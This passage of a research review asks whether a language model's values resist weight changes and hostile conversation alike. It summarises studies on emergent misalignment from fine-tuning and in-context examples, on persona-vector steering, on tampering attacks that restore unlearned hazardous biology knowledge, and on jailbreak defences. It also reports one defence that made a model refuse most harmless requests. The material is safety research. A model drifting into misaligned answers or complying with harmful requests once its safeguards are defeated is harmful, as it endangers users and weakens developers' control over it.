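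Fine-tuning can resemble context more closely than rounding does. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) point out in *Where is the Mind?* that a simple LoRA correction can learn to add the same list of numbers b to every token's activations. If b points along a direction v that represents a trait, fine-tuning has the same effect as steering the model along v. A conversation that pushes activations along v would strengthen the same trait. It therefore matters whether training and context push activations along the same directions.

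### Persona vectors

In 2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that represent character traits. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes how to find one. The researcher starts with a trait's name and a short description, such as "sycophancy: excessive agreeableness and flattery". Another model writes pairs of system prompts, one meant to bring out the trait and one meant to suppress it. The model under study replies under both, and the persona vector is

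v = (average activation in replies that show the trait) − (average activation in replies that suppress it).

Steering the model along v strengthens the trait, and steering against v weakens it. Chen, Arditi and colleagues mainly studied evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making things up) in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. These traits of character and behaviour overlap with a model's values, but studying them doesn't show how the model would rank honesty against loyalty.

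The same vector can track changes from prompts and from training. The position of the activations along this vector at the end of a prompt predicts how strongly the next reply will show the trait. According to Beckmann and Butlin, the vectors also predicted and controlled the personality shifts caused by narrow fine-tuning. The link with prompts is partly built in, because the vectors were derived from prompts. The link with training is more surprising, because the vectors were found without changing any weights.

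Researchers can use this link to protect a model during fine-tuning by adding the bad trait's vector to its activations. For example, suppose the training data is easiest to fit when the activations sit 2 units along the evil direction. Normally, training would change the weights until they produced those 2 units. If researchers add the 2 units themselves, the weights don't need to change to produce them, and the activations return to 0 along that direction when researchers stop adding the vector after training.

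Subtracting 2 units during training should do the opposite, because the weights would have to produce 4 units to compensate. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) cites an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt that fits this prediction. Steering a 7-billion-parameter model away from a persona direction during harmful fine-tuning raised its rate of misaligned answers from 24% to 51%. Drake and Eberstadt ran each condition only once, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

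Beckmann and Butlin describe a study by Gilg and colleagues that found a direction representing how much a model likes a task. For the default assistant, activity along this direction was high for creative writing and low for writing a phishing email, but it became high for phishing when the model took on an evil persona. At least in this case, changing the character changed the model's preferences as well as the tone of its replies. Training or conversation that moves a model between characters could therefore change its values too.

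Persona vectors are not independent. Fine-tuning tends to shift a model's activations along several at once, so a rise along the evil vector doesn't prove that evil is the trait that changed. Finding that prompts and training shift one model along the same direction also doesn't show that models that resist the shift from prompts will resist it from training.

### Emergent misalignment from examples in the context

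The earlier experiments produced emergent misalignment by fine-tuning on narrow harmful data, but it can also occur without fine-tuning. Afonin and colleagues put harmful examples into the context and found that some models then gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested which features of the context cause this.

The researchers collected sets of eight harmful answers about risky investments or extreme sports, and a further set of false beliefs. They presented each set both as demonstrations and as documents. The demonstrations showed the answers as the assistant's replies to earlier questions, with a space for the next reply. The documents contained the same answers as excerpts to consult. The researchers then asked up to 64 broader questions, and another model judged whether the replies were coherent and misaligned.

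| Model | Subject of the examples | Misaligned after demonstrations | Misaligned after documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Extreme sports | 32.3% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Finance | 30.6% | 0.6% |
| Grok 4.1 | False beliefs | 12.5% | 0% |
| Grok 4.1 | Finance | 10.9% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | False beliefs | 6.2% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Finance | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.5 | Finance or false beliefs | 0% | 0% |
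| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | Finance or false beliefs | 0% | 0% |

The zeros for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 come from a screening test with only 32 answers per condition. A model that gives no misaligned answers in 32 tries could still have a true misalignment rate as high as about 10%.

Gemini's misalignment extended beyond subjects close to the examples. After finance demonstrations, its misalignment rate was still 28.6% on 35 questions unrelated to money, physical risk, health or crime. Reading harmful documents rarely caused misalignment on its own, but when Liu and colleagues told Gemini to continue the documents' style and attitude, the rate rose from 0% to 68%. The same instruction with safe documents produced no misaligned answers, so both harmful content and a cue to continue it were necessary.

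This fits the earlier finding that models tend to continue patterns in their own replies, but more examples did not always make Gemini worse. With one set of finance examples, the rate was about 40% for two to eight examples and only 7.8% for 64, as the model began to refuse more often. The number of harmful turns therefore doesn't reliably predict how much a context will change a model's behavior.

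Some evidence suggests that misalignment from examples in the context works differently from misalignment caused by training. Li and colleagues found a link between closeness to the training data and harmful answers, but it did not hold for examples in the context. Across four models, the correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.75 after training on insecure code, but +0.43 with eight harmful examples in the context. However, the examples were answers to open-ended questions, while the distances appear to have been measured from the insecure code. If so, there was little reason to expect a negative correlation, and a fairer test would measure distance from the examples themselves.

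The paper also found that misalignment does not always correspond to the same direction in the activations, even when training causes it. In Olmo 3.1 32B, the directions for bad medical advice and risky financial advice were very similar (0.77, where 1 means identical), but the directions for medical advice and insecure code were almost perpendicular (−0.04). Removing the medical model's own direction cut its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction raised them to 15.3%. Two harmful datasets can therefore push one model in different directions, so a dataset and a conversation might too.

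Liu and colleagues looked in another model, gpt-oss-20B, for an activation direction that causes misalignment from examples. They found a direction along which the activations moved when the model continued harmful text, but steering the model away from it reduced misalignment only slightly, and no more than steering along some control directions did. Misalignment from examples might therefore depend on some other direction, or on no single direction.

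### A persona subspace present before fine-tuning

The strongest evidence for shared structure comes from Nadaf's July 2026 study of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Nadaf looked for persona directions in the model before any harmful fine-tuning. He had the model generate a reply under a neutral system prompt, then ran that reply back through the model twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the same speaker as careful. The reply was identical both times, so any difference in the activations had to come from the description of the speaker.

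Nadaf used these differences to find four main directions, which together form a subspace, in each of four fields, including code and sports. The subspaces for different fields overlapped by 51% on average, compared with 0.08% for random subspaces. Most of the overlap was also distinct from the directions for writing style, so it did not simply represent a formal or casual style.

Fine-tuning the model on harmful advice normally made 27.7% of its answers to unrelated questions misaligned. Nadaf then repeated the training while removing the persona subspace from the activations at every step, and also tried several related interventions:

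| Intervention | Misaligned answers | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the subspace from activations during fine-tuning | 0.0% | 27.5% with a random subspace removed |
| Remove the subspace from gradients during fine-tuning | 26.6% | 26.7% with nothing removed |
| Add the subspace to the original model's activations | Up to 45.4% | No misalignment with a random direction added |

Adding the subspace to the original model made it misaligned without changing any weights, so a conversation that pushed the activations far enough in the same direction should have a similar effect. The subspace overlaps with the Assistant Axis, along which models drift in conversations about therapy and philosophy, but the two are not the same. When Nadaf excluded the overlapping part, removing the rest of the subspace still kept misalignment at 0.0%.

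Removing the subspace from the activations has a different effect from removing it from the gradients. Removing it from the gradients stops certain matrices from learning to write along it directly, but they can still learn to write along some other direction r, which a later layer converts into the persona direction. Removing it from the activations blocks both routes, because it deletes the persona direction however it got there. The indirect route would also explain why Glass and colleagues saw refusals return after fine-tuning, although the edit to the weights remained almost intact.

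The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the activation experiments trained seven types of matrix in each block and the gradient experiments trained only two. Each had its own control, which supports the conclusion that one intervention worked and the other did not, but where Nadaf applied the projection may not be the only reason for the difference.

Removing the subspace during training also stopped the model from learning the harmful advice it was being trained to give, and the score for this fell from 0.90 to 0. Some of the fall was automatic, because Nadaf used the same alignment ratings to measure both the narrow behaviour and the broad misalignment. Still, the intervention may have prevented the model from representing any bad character, which is a much less targeted effect than preventing a bad character from spreading to other subjects. Removing the subspace only after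 training, as the model wrote its answers, eliminated just 36% of the misalignment. The subspace seems necessary for the misalignment to form but not for all of it to persist.

The subspace existed before the harmful fine-tuning, but the model had already gone through post-training, so the study doesn't show whether pretraining created it. The study also covers only one model.

In Liu and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct gave no misaligned answers after seeing eight harmful finance examples in its prompt. In Nadaf's tests, harmful fine-tuning made over a quarter of the same model's answers misaligned. The two sets of tests used different questions and judges, and the fine-tuning used thousands of examples rather than eight. Even so, a model can contain a direction that produces misalignment and be pushed along it by fine-tuning but not by a few examples in a prompt.

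### Two opposing predictions

Whether the two kinds of stability are correlated depends on why the model's choices change. Its preference might be so weak that almost any disturbance could reverse it, or a particular disturbance might push it strongly towards a particular answer.

The margin model can represent both explanations. If a model prefers honesty to loyalty by a margin m, a disturbance with a consistent shift b and noise σ flips the choice with probability

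P(flip) = Φ(−(m + b)/σ).

The table applies this formula to four imaginary models, with σ equal to 1.

| Explanation | Model | Margin m | Shift b from rounding | Shift b from conversation | Flips after rounding | Flips after conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak preferences | A | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 31% | 31% |
| Weak preferences | B | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2% | 2% |
| Separate pushes | C | 1 | −1.5 | 0 | 69% | 16% |
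| Separate pushes | D | 1 | 0 | −1.5 | 16% | 69% |

Models A and B differ only in how strong their preferences are, and B is more stable under both disturbances. If most models differed in this way, the two kinds of stability would correlate. A developer could then learn something about a model's stability over long conversations by testing a copy with rounded weights, which takes much less compute than running the conversations.

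C and D have equally strong preferences, but rounding happens to push C away from honesty and conversation pushes D away from it, so C is stable only in conversation and D only under rounding. If the pushes were unrelated across many models with similar margins, the correlation between stability under rounding and stability in conversation would be about zero, and testing one would not help predict the other.

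A third possibility is that harmful training and a harmful conversation both push models along the same persona direction, and that some models resist this push better than others. The two kinds of stability would then correlate even among models with equal margins. That correlation might not extend to compression by rounding, because rounding errors have no particular reason to point along a persona direction. Adding random directions to Nadaf's model did not make it misaligned.

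A large margin protects a model's choice only if it is large compared with the shift a disturbance causes. Suppose two models are identical except that one doubles all its final scores. Its margins are twice as large, but so are the shifts caused by rounding and conversation, and the same choices flip in both models. Researchers comparing margins across models should therefore divide each model's margins by the typical shift that a small, random disturbance causes in that model.

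### Which observations would favour each explanation

A positive correlation across models would not be enough to show that weak preferences cause it. Researchers would also need to compare dilemmas on which the models have similar margins after the adjustment above. If weak preferences fully explain the correlation, it should disappear in this comparison, because the models no longer differ in preference strength. If it remains, something else must contribute to it, such as resistance along a persona direction or general capability.

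The two explanations also make different predictions about individual dilemmas within one model. If weak preferences are responsible, the closest choices should flip first under both rounding and conversation, and they should flip in both directions. If rounding and conversation push the model separately, rounding might reverse some strong preferences for honesty and leave weak preferences for loyalty unchanged, while conversation might affect a different set of dilemmas.

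Nadaf calculated how much the first step of training would move the model towards misaligned answers on 75 groups of prompts. The shifts from training on insecure code and from training on the same code presented as teaching material had a correlation of 0.99 across the groups. Because the code was identical in both datasets, the two training steps were bound to be similar, so this result is weak evidence that some answers are easy to move whatever the cause. A convincing test would compare disturbances that have little in common, such as random noise in the weights and a long conversation about gardening.

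The choice of conversation matters for the same reason. A user who keeps arguing for loyalty pushes the model in one direction, so a shift towards loyalty would not be evidence against the role of weak preferences in general. One-sided arguments are better compared with fine-tuning on one-sided data, and neutral conversations with random noise.

Researchers can test how rounding a model's weights changes its choices by reversing the rounding error, as the 4-bit refusal study did. If rounding only flips choices where the model's preference was weak, the original and reversed errors should flip similar numbers of choices and leave the average unchanged. If the error pushes choices in a particular direction, reversing it should move the average the other way. In the two models where refusal clearly shifted, the estimated shift did change direction when the error was reversed, which supports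 the second explanation. Nobody has yet run the same test on a model's broader values.

Researchers could test whether harmful fine-tuning and a harmful conversation change a model's choices through the same persona direction by removing that direction from the activations in both cases and giving the model the same dilemmas again. If fewer choices then flipped in both cases, and removing a random direction made no difference, the two would share a cause. If fewer choices flipped in only one case, they would not share that cause, even if the model's answers had changed in the same way.

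## Whether resistance to weight changes goes with resistance to changes through input

If some models are generally more resistant to change than others, a model that keeps its behaviour when its weights change should also keep it when a user tries to change it through the input. Researchers have tested this for hazardous knowledge and for refusal, mostly with single prompts instead of long conversations. The result seems to depend on the kind of weight change. Mild, untargeted damage to the weights affects roughly the same models as hostile prompts do. Training aimed at the protected behaviour does not show this overlap, and some defences work against weight changes or against hostile prompts but not both.

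### Sixty-five models trained to forget

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, come closest to a direct test of this question. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to forget biology that could help someone cause harm, using eight forgetting methods and saving eight checkpoints from each. They also included one published model, for a total of 65. They used a multiple-choice quiz to measure how much of the knowledge each model still showed. The original model scored 70%, and guessing would score 25%.

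The researchers then tried to bring the knowledge back in eleven ways. Five changed only the input, and two altered the activations while the model ran. The other four changed the weights. One pruned 15% of them, one fine-tuned the model on Wikipedia text, and two used different kinds of fine-tuning on biology papers. Each test measured how much the model's quiz accuracy rose, so a lower score means more resistance.

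Across the 65 models, results on the five input tests agreed closely, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.97. Results on the weight and activation tests agreed less well, with the input tests and with one another. Pruning and the Wikipedia fine-tuning gave results most like those of the input tests, particularly the tests that searched for prompts without using the model's gradients. Results for the two kinds of biology fine-tuning differed from the rest. Biology papers push the model in a definite direction, while pruning and Wikipedia text have no particular connection with biology and so probably reveal how weakly a model suppresses its knowledge, as the weak-preference explanation in the previous section would predict.

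The UK AI Security Institute supplied another input test that most of the team could not see. Correlations with this test were weaker, but results from pruning and the Wikipedia fine-tuning still correlated with it. The Institute also used its own set of biology questions. After allowing for the overlap between the two sets, Che and colleagues found that most weight and activation results on the first set predicted little about the second, except for those from pruning and the Wikipedia fine-tuning. Resistance therefore transferred only partly between two sets of biology questions, and moral dilemmas differ from both sets much more than the sets differ from each other.

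### Three components of robustness

Che and colleagues used principal component analysis to find out how much the eleven tests had in common. They made a table with a row for each model and a column for each test, then looked for the combinations of columns, called components, that varied most from model to model. Three components explained 89% of the variation. Three would have explained only 27% if the tests had nothing in common and varied equally, while one would have explained nearly all of it if a single trait decided every result.

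The tests clearly have something in common. The first component mainly separated the two kinds of biology fine-tuning from everything else, so what they share is not a single, general resistance to change.

The researchers gave more weight to models that had forgotten successfully, according to the formula

forgetting score = (fall in quiz accuracy − fall in general ability) / (fall in quiz accuracy that would reach guessing).

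The best model's quiz accuracy fell by 44 of a possible 45 points and its general ability fell by about 1 point, which gives (44 − 1)/45, or 0.96. This weighting matters because a checkpoint from early in the forgetting process has little to regain, so its small rises on every test would make it look robust even though it isn't.

Still, the 89% figure may overstate how much the tests share. The analysis centred the columns but apparently did not put them on a common scale, so the tests with the largest rises have the most influence on the result. The checkpoints are also related, because each method contributed eight snapshots of one training run. Che and colleagues say that their data points are not independent and treat their p-values only as a rough guide. If the effective sample size is closer to eight than 65, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.70 for its 95% confidence interval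 to exclude zero.

### Strong tests and informative tests

The stronger of the two biology fine-tuning tests raised quiz accuracy at least as much as the best input test did in 64 of the 65 models. It raised accuracy at least as much as the Institute's input test did in 60 of the 65. A developer can therefore get a cautious estimate of what hostile prompts might achieve by fine-tuning the model and testing it again.

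This is a different claim from saying that the two results go together. A test that lifted every model to 65% would beat almost any input test while telling us nothing about which models resist prompts best. The strongest weight and activation tests came fairly close to doing that, as the best checkpoints from five of the eight forgetting methods show:

| Forgetting method | Before testing | After the strongest input test | After the strongest weight or activation test |
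|---|---|---|---|
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Representation noising | 29% | 30% | 65% |
| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Tamper attack resistance (TAR) | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Rerouting resisted prompts almost completely, but a change to the weights or activations recovered nearly everything. Random misdirection resisted prompts less well and changes to the weights or activations somewhat better. TAR, which trains a model against simulated fine-tuning, resisted both well. But its resistance is of little use because the model then struggled to write fluently, with a conversation score of 0.12 against 0.78 for the original.

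Weight and activation tests helped somewhat in predicting the worst result from any input test. Che and colleagues made these predictions from sets of four tests. The correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.77 when the sets contained only input tests and 0.83 when they could also include weight and activation tests. Including those tests did not consistently improve predictions of the average input-test result.

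### Nine models trained to refuse

The same team ran the eleven tests on nine existing versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this time measuring compliance with harmful requests. Eight versions were meant to refuse such requests, and the ninth was trained to comply with any request. Three components explained 96% of the variation. This is less impressive than it sounds because nine models can produce at most eight components.

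The researchers found no clear correlation between the weight or activation tests and the single-turn input tests, but nine models are too few to determine whether one exists.

One further input test did involve conversation. It used a proprietary method from Haize Labs, a company that tests AI systems, that pursues a harmful request over several turns. Plots in the paper's appendix show that models whose compliance rose more under the weight and activation tests also tended to show a larger rise under this method. This is the study's only evidence about multi-turn interaction, and it gives some support to the idea of a shared trait. The ninth model may account for some of the correlation, though, because a model that already complies has little room to rise under any test. That alone would raise the correlation, and repeating the analysis without that model would show by how much.

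A model's resistance to single prompts is a poor guide to its resistance over many turns. In *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3-8B to return to a refusal even when its reply had already begun harmfully. Their best version cut the success rate of attacks that supply a harmful beginning from 54.7% to 3.4%, but the success rate of multi-turn attacks, which ran for two to ten turns, fell only from 52.1% to 44.7%. Cheon found a similar gap between single-turn and multi-turn results for scientific claims. Mistral-7B's answers barely changed when a single turn raised doubts about climate change, but the model asserted the consensus noticeably more after five turns of mounting doubt.

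Che and colleagues' results are only indirect evidence about the stability of values, because they measured suppressed knowledge and refusal instead. Nearly all their input tests took a single turn. All their models descend from one Llama model, so the study can't show whether models from different developers would follow the same pattern.

### A defence that works against prompts but not training

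Chua, Wu and colleagues introduced the defence HARC in a July 2026 paper of the same name. It is a counterexample to the idea that a single property makes models resist both weight changes and changes through input. If one property did this, a defence that improved it should help against both.

HARC builds on the finding that models use one direction in their activations for recognising harm and a different one for refusing. Chua and colleagues found that hostile prompts succeed by suppressing one of these directions, or both, before the model starts to reply. HARC trains the model to activate the two together. If p_harm and p_ref measure how closely the activations align with each direction, the training penalty on a harmful request is

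max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref),

where m is the required level. Suppose m is 0.5 and the model recognises the harm (0.6) but shows little sign of refusing (0.1). The penalty is 0.4, all of it from the missing refusal. HARC applies the same penalty while the model writes its reply, since a model often recognises harmful content as it produces it. A further penalty keeps the model's answers to harmless requests close to the original's.

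The average harmfulness of replies to four kinds of hostile prompt, scored from 0 to 1, fell from 0.43 to 0.09 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.63 to 0.13 for Qwen-2.5-7B. Both models kept their general abilities and still seldom refused requests needlessly.

The researchers then fine-tuned the protected Llama model on harmful examples. After about 160 of them, it behaved like the unprotected original. The protection from ordinary refusal training lasted about as long. Circuit breaking, also called representation rerouting, had done slightly worse than HARC against prompts, with a harmfulness score of 0.12, but it remained partly effective until about 400 harmful training examples. A fourth method, RepBend, remained effective throughout, but the model trained with it also refused 88% of the harmless requests in one test.

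Chua and colleagues explain the difference by how much of the network each defence alters. HARC changes only a small region of the activations, which carries harm recognition and refusal. This leaves other abilities intact, but it also means an attacker needs to disturb only that region. Circuit breaking redirects all the activations at two layers, so an attacker has more to undo.

The explanation is plausible, but the paper does not test it separately. It is also in slight tension with Glass and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning can bring refusal back while leaving an edit to the weights almost intact. If training can restore a behaviour by another route, it may also be able to remove one that way, and the size of the region that a defence altered would then matter less. The experiment may also be biased, because the harmful examples came from the same procedure that Chua and colleagues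 used to find HARC's directions in replies, and so may have been unusually good at disturbing those directions. A second set of harmful examples from an unrelated source would show whether 160 is typical.

HARC is meant to defend against attackers who can only write prompts, so its collapse under training does not mean it failed at its purpose. But the collapse does mean that a developer cannot infer resistance to weight changes from resistance to changes through input, or vice versa.

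### Defences built for weight changes

Some evidence points the other way. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks*, a 2026 paper, describes a method called PATCHER that protects a model against harmful fine-tuning and, as a side effect, against hostile prompts. The method first fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful examples for a few hundred steps and records the total change in the weights, δ. It then trains the original weights, θ, to give safe replies both with and without that change, by minimising

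α · L(θ + δ) + (1 − α) · L(θ),

where L is the loss on safe replies and α sets the balance (0.5 in the main experiments). The researchers reuse each δ for many training steps, because computing a new one every time would cost too much.

The paper compares five ways of training Qwen2.5-1.5B to be safe. The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded after fine-tuning on a mixture of harmful examples and mathematics, and how often three kinds of hostile prompt succeeded, on average, without that fine-tuning.

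| Safety training | Success after harmful fine-tuning | Success of hostile prompts |
|---|---|---|
| PATCHER | 18.2% | 23.3% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on safe replies | 56.0% | 53.7% |
| Booster | 57.4% | 46.2% |
| Vaccine | 72.6% | 79.0% |
| TAR | 91.2% | 69.3% |

The two rankings are similar, with a rank correlation of 0.8. Vaccine and TAR, two defences designed for weight changes, did worse than ordinary training in both rankings. But with only five methods, agreement this close would occur by chance about 7% of the time. Both columns also give final rates instead of changes, so a method that taught refusal badly in the first place would look bad in both, even if neither disturbance changed the model much.

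TAR's results show that a defence's label is a poor guide to how it will perform. TAR resisted weight changes in Che and colleagues' tests but greatly reduced fluency, and it came last under fine-tuning here. Zhao and colleagues tested a TAR model whose protection covered biology knowledge, and multi-turn requests succeeded 51.1% of the time, against 52.1% for the original model. Protecting one capability against retraining had no measurable effect on refusal in conversation. A representation-rerouting model in the same comparison reduced the rate to 21.3%.

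*Deep Ignorance* (2025) shows why a model can resist weight changes without resisting changes through input. The researchers removed documents about hazardous biology from the pretraining data, so the model never learned the material and fine-tuning had less to recover. But the filtered models could still use harmful information when it appeared in the context. Circuit breaking, which affects how a model uses the text in its context, stopped them from answering even when the prompt contained the answer.

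Combining filtering with circuit breaking gave the best results overall, but no model withstood harmful fine-tuning and helpful context together. Adequate results against each separately therefore did not guarantee safety when the weights and the input changed at once.

### Values and refusal in the same models

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, August 2026) deals more directly with values, testing whether they last longer when a model is trained on them from the beginning of pretraining. The researchers wrote a constitution and had another model add short first-person reflections based on it to about 10% of the pretraining documents. They trained models with 3 billion parameters on the same 500 billion tokens. Some were trained on the reflections throughout pretraining, one only in its last stage, and others never. All the models then had identical post-training.

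In one test, each model chose among four actions, only one of which followed the constitution. Another used two-option dilemmas to rank sixteen values and to count how often the model chose a risky action. The models with early reflections ranked truthfulness and justice highest, and the rest preferred learning and creativity. One model with early reflections chose the risky action about 18 percentage points less often than the model with no reflections. The researchers judged only 42.8% of the dataset's existing risk labels clearly correct and dropped the other dilemmas from the risk score. In a third test, which measured refusal of jailbreaks, late reflections worked at least as well as early ones.

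Minder and colleagues then disturbed the finished models in three ways. They removed a refusal direction from the weights, much as Glass and colleagues did. Separately, they left the weights unchanged and replaced the usual chat format with a plain transcript containing five short factual exchanges. They also trained the models further on 60,000 examples of chemistry teaching material.

| Disturbance | Value readouts | Resistance to jailbreaks |
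|---|---|---|
| Refusal direction removed from the weights | Worse, but models with early reflections still led | Broke down in all models |
| Chat format replaced, weights unchanged | Barely changed | Broke down in all models |
| Further training on chemistry | Worse, but models with early reflections still led | Fell in all models |

The models with early reflections kept their lead in values under both weight changes and context changes, so the two kinds of resistance did go together for values. Their gains in refusal failed under both kinds of change. These models were harder to jailbreak than the others at first, but they lost more of their resistance under both the weight edit and the format change. The further training raised the success rate of direct harmful requests from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Mixing in 3,000 examples from the earlier safety training kept it near 2%.

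In these models, refusal was fragile under both weight changes and changes through input, and values were sturdier under both, which is some support for a link between the two kinds of stability. But this evidence comes from comparing readouts. Showing that models which resist one kind of change also resist the other would require comparing how far each model moved, and that can't be inferred from one model continuing to score higher than another. If one model's score falls from 80 to 70 and another's from 60 to 55, the first still leads but has moved twice as far. Minder and colleagues say that the weight edit and the chemistry training removed many of the benefits. The models with reflections lost more refusal, but this is also ambiguous because they had more to lose.

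Replacing the chat format is also a very mild change of context. Five questions about things like the capital of France don't challenge a model's values, and they are far fewer than a hundred turns. The weight edit targeted refusal directly, so refusal unsurprisingly weakened more than values did. The chemistry training is a fairer comparison because it targeted neither refusal nor values, and the value advantage again lasted better than the resistance to jailbreaks.

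Some of the apparent decline in values after the chemistry training may come from a change in how the models respond to questions. The models largely stopped answering with a single letter, and in one model the probability of the four answer letters fell from 0.60 to 0.14. The researchers reworded the constitution test to get usable answers.

### No study yet correlates the two for values

A search of recent preprints turned up no study that scores the same models' values under weight changes and over long interaction and then correlates the scores, though one search could easily miss such a study. *Model vs. User* supplies part of what one would need. For each conversation it calculates total variation, the average size of the change in the expressed value from one turn to the next:

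TV = (|A₂ − A₁| + |A₃ − A₂| + … + |A_T − A_(T−1)|) / (T − 1),

where A_t is the value score at turn t and T is the number of turns. Without steering, this was 0.89 to 1.05 for Qwen3-14B, 0.51 to 0.59 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama and 0.40 to 0.48 for the 8-billion one. The order largely stayed the same when the researchers steered the models. Fluctuation in conversation thus looks like a fairly consistent property of a model.

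The study did not change any weights, and it covered only three models. Total variation, like Jamshidi and colleagues' running total of drift, includes movement that later reverses. The models that Minder and colleagues released would be a useful starting point for the missing comparison between the two kinds of resistance, because they share their post-training but differ in their values.

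## How fine-tuned and compressed models hold up over long interaction

The app user in the running case talks for a hundred turns to a copy of the model whose weights someone has changed. The copy's values may match the original's at the start but shift more easily as the conversation goes on. Testing for this requires the crossed design, and most of the studies below carry out only part of it. They change the weights and then measure how consistent the model is across repeated answers, assigned characters or a few turns. Whether training raises or lowers this consistency depends on the kind of training.

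### Repeated answers in character

Fine-tuning on insecure code, the usual cause of emergent misalignment, also makes a model less consistent when it answers the same question repeatedly in character. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) compared each of four models (GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Qwen3-235B and Qwen3.5-397B) with a copy fine-tuned on insecure code and a control copy fine-tuned on secure code. Every version played 100 characters, such as a tour guide who specializes in Himalayan plants, and answered 30 questions about morality on a scale from 0 to 5. Each character answered every question ten times, with the question worded identically each time, which gave about 30,000 ratings per version. These ratings measure the values of the assigned characters, not the model's own priorities.

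Let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of the ten ratings that one character gives to one question. Robustness is

R = 1 / (average of σ over all characters and questions).

A character that answers 3 every time contributes a σ of 0 to the average. A character that answers 1 five times and 5 five times also has a mean of 3, but its σ is about 2.1. The second metric, susceptibility (S), measures how much the characters differ from one another. It is the standard deviation of μ across the 100 characters, calculated for each question and then averaged over all the questions.

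Robustness (R) fell by an average of 75% after training on insecure code and 60% after training on secure code. Because R is the reciprocal of the variation in repeated answers, these falls mean that answers varied 4 times and 2.5 times as much as before, respectively. How much of the effect is attributed to fine-tuning in general depends on which scale is used. Training on secure code reduced R by four-fifths as much as training on insecure code, but added only half as much variation (1.5 versus 3 times the original amount).

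When a secure-code copy varied its answers to a question, it usually alternated between neighbouring ratings, such as 3 and 4, while the insecure-code copies more often changed the substance of the answer. GPT-4o's ratings differed by at least four points for 109 of the 3,000 pairs of character and question after insecure-code training, for 2 after secure-code training, and for none in the original model.

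Susceptibility rose by 70% on average after insecure-code training. This doesn't necessarily mean that the models portrayed the characters more vividly, because choosing more answers at the ends of the scale can raise susceptibility by itself. GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 for 73% of its answers, up from 19%. Costa and Vicente interpret the results as a collapse of the mechanisms that keep characters distinct and consistent. As further evidence, they report that Qwen3's activations for 1,000 character prompts varied along fewer directions after insecure-code training. The effect was small in most layers and clearest in the last ones.

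A general loss of ability does not seem to explain the results, at least for GPT-4o. Its accuracy on a knowledge test did not fall detectably, and it answered 300 simple lookup questions in the same format without error. The Qwen results are harder to interpret because the control was also badly damaged. The control, the secure-code copy of Qwen3, scored 45.6 out of 100 for coherence on open-ended questions, down from 98.8. A gentler recipe, with a learning rate 20 times lower and larger batches, did less harm. In two Qwen models, it cut robustness by 26% when the training data was good medical advice and by 38% to 47% when the data was harmful. The 60% figure is therefore a poor estimate of the effect of careful fine-tuning on harmless data.

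The experiment used a sampling temperature of 0.1, which multiplies the margin between any two ratings by ten before sampling. If a character prefers a rating of 4 to a rating of 2 by a margin of 0.5, it picks 4 about 99% of the time. If the margin is only 0.1, it picks 4 about 73% of the time. Answers vary at this temperature only when two ratings are almost tied, so a fall in R after fine-tuning probably means that more questions are nearly tied. A longer conversation should change the answers to those questions most easily.

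The experiment doesn't test that prediction, because it asked every question in a new conversation. Ten answers to the same prompt show how much a model's replies vary by chance in one short context. They don't show whether its replies would drift over a long conversation, since noisy answers can keep the same average for a hundred turns and repeatable answers can all shift together.

### When a smaller spread is not greater stability

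Another experiment seems to show the opposite effect of fine-tuning. In *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction*, Rajput, Song and colleagues (2026) trained models on personal essays labelled with the writers' scores on the Big Five personality traits. They then had the models answer a personality questionnaire as each of the 32 types formed by combining high or low scores on the five traits. Fine-tuning reduced the spread of the answers by about 15% to 33% in four models, with each of three answer formats. The paper calls this figure a variance in one place and a standard deviation in another. If it is a standard deviation, the variance fell by 28% to 55%.

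The paper calculates this spread over the 32 personality types, which makes it more like Costa and Vicente's susceptibility. It is not the opposite of their robustness, because the models always gave their most likely answer, and asking the same question again would have produced almost no variation. The spread could fall because the models answered more steadily, or because they played all the types in much the same way.

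The accuracy results are consistent with the less favorable explanation. No fine-tuned model reproduced the full profile for more than 2 of the 32 types, and guessing would get one right on average. The best score, 3 out of 32, came from Gemma-7B before fine-tuning. A model that answered "3" to every question would show no variation, but this wouldn't mean it had a stable personality. Studies that report a fall in variation therefore need to show that the model still distinguishes between the characters or values it is supposed to express.

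### Training that steadies later turns

Some training helps a model keep its character after the first turn. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained three small models to take on eleven characters, using a separate copy of each model for each character. Most of the characters are manners of speaking, such as sarcastic or poetic, but three concern values more directly: a loving one, one that puts the flourishing of humanity first, and a malicious one.

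The training has two stages. In the first, distillation, a larger model writes replies in character, and preference optimization trains the small model to favour them over its own ordinary replies. In the second, introspection, the small model writes about its own character and holds ten-turn conversations with itself, then trains on the resulting 12,000 texts.

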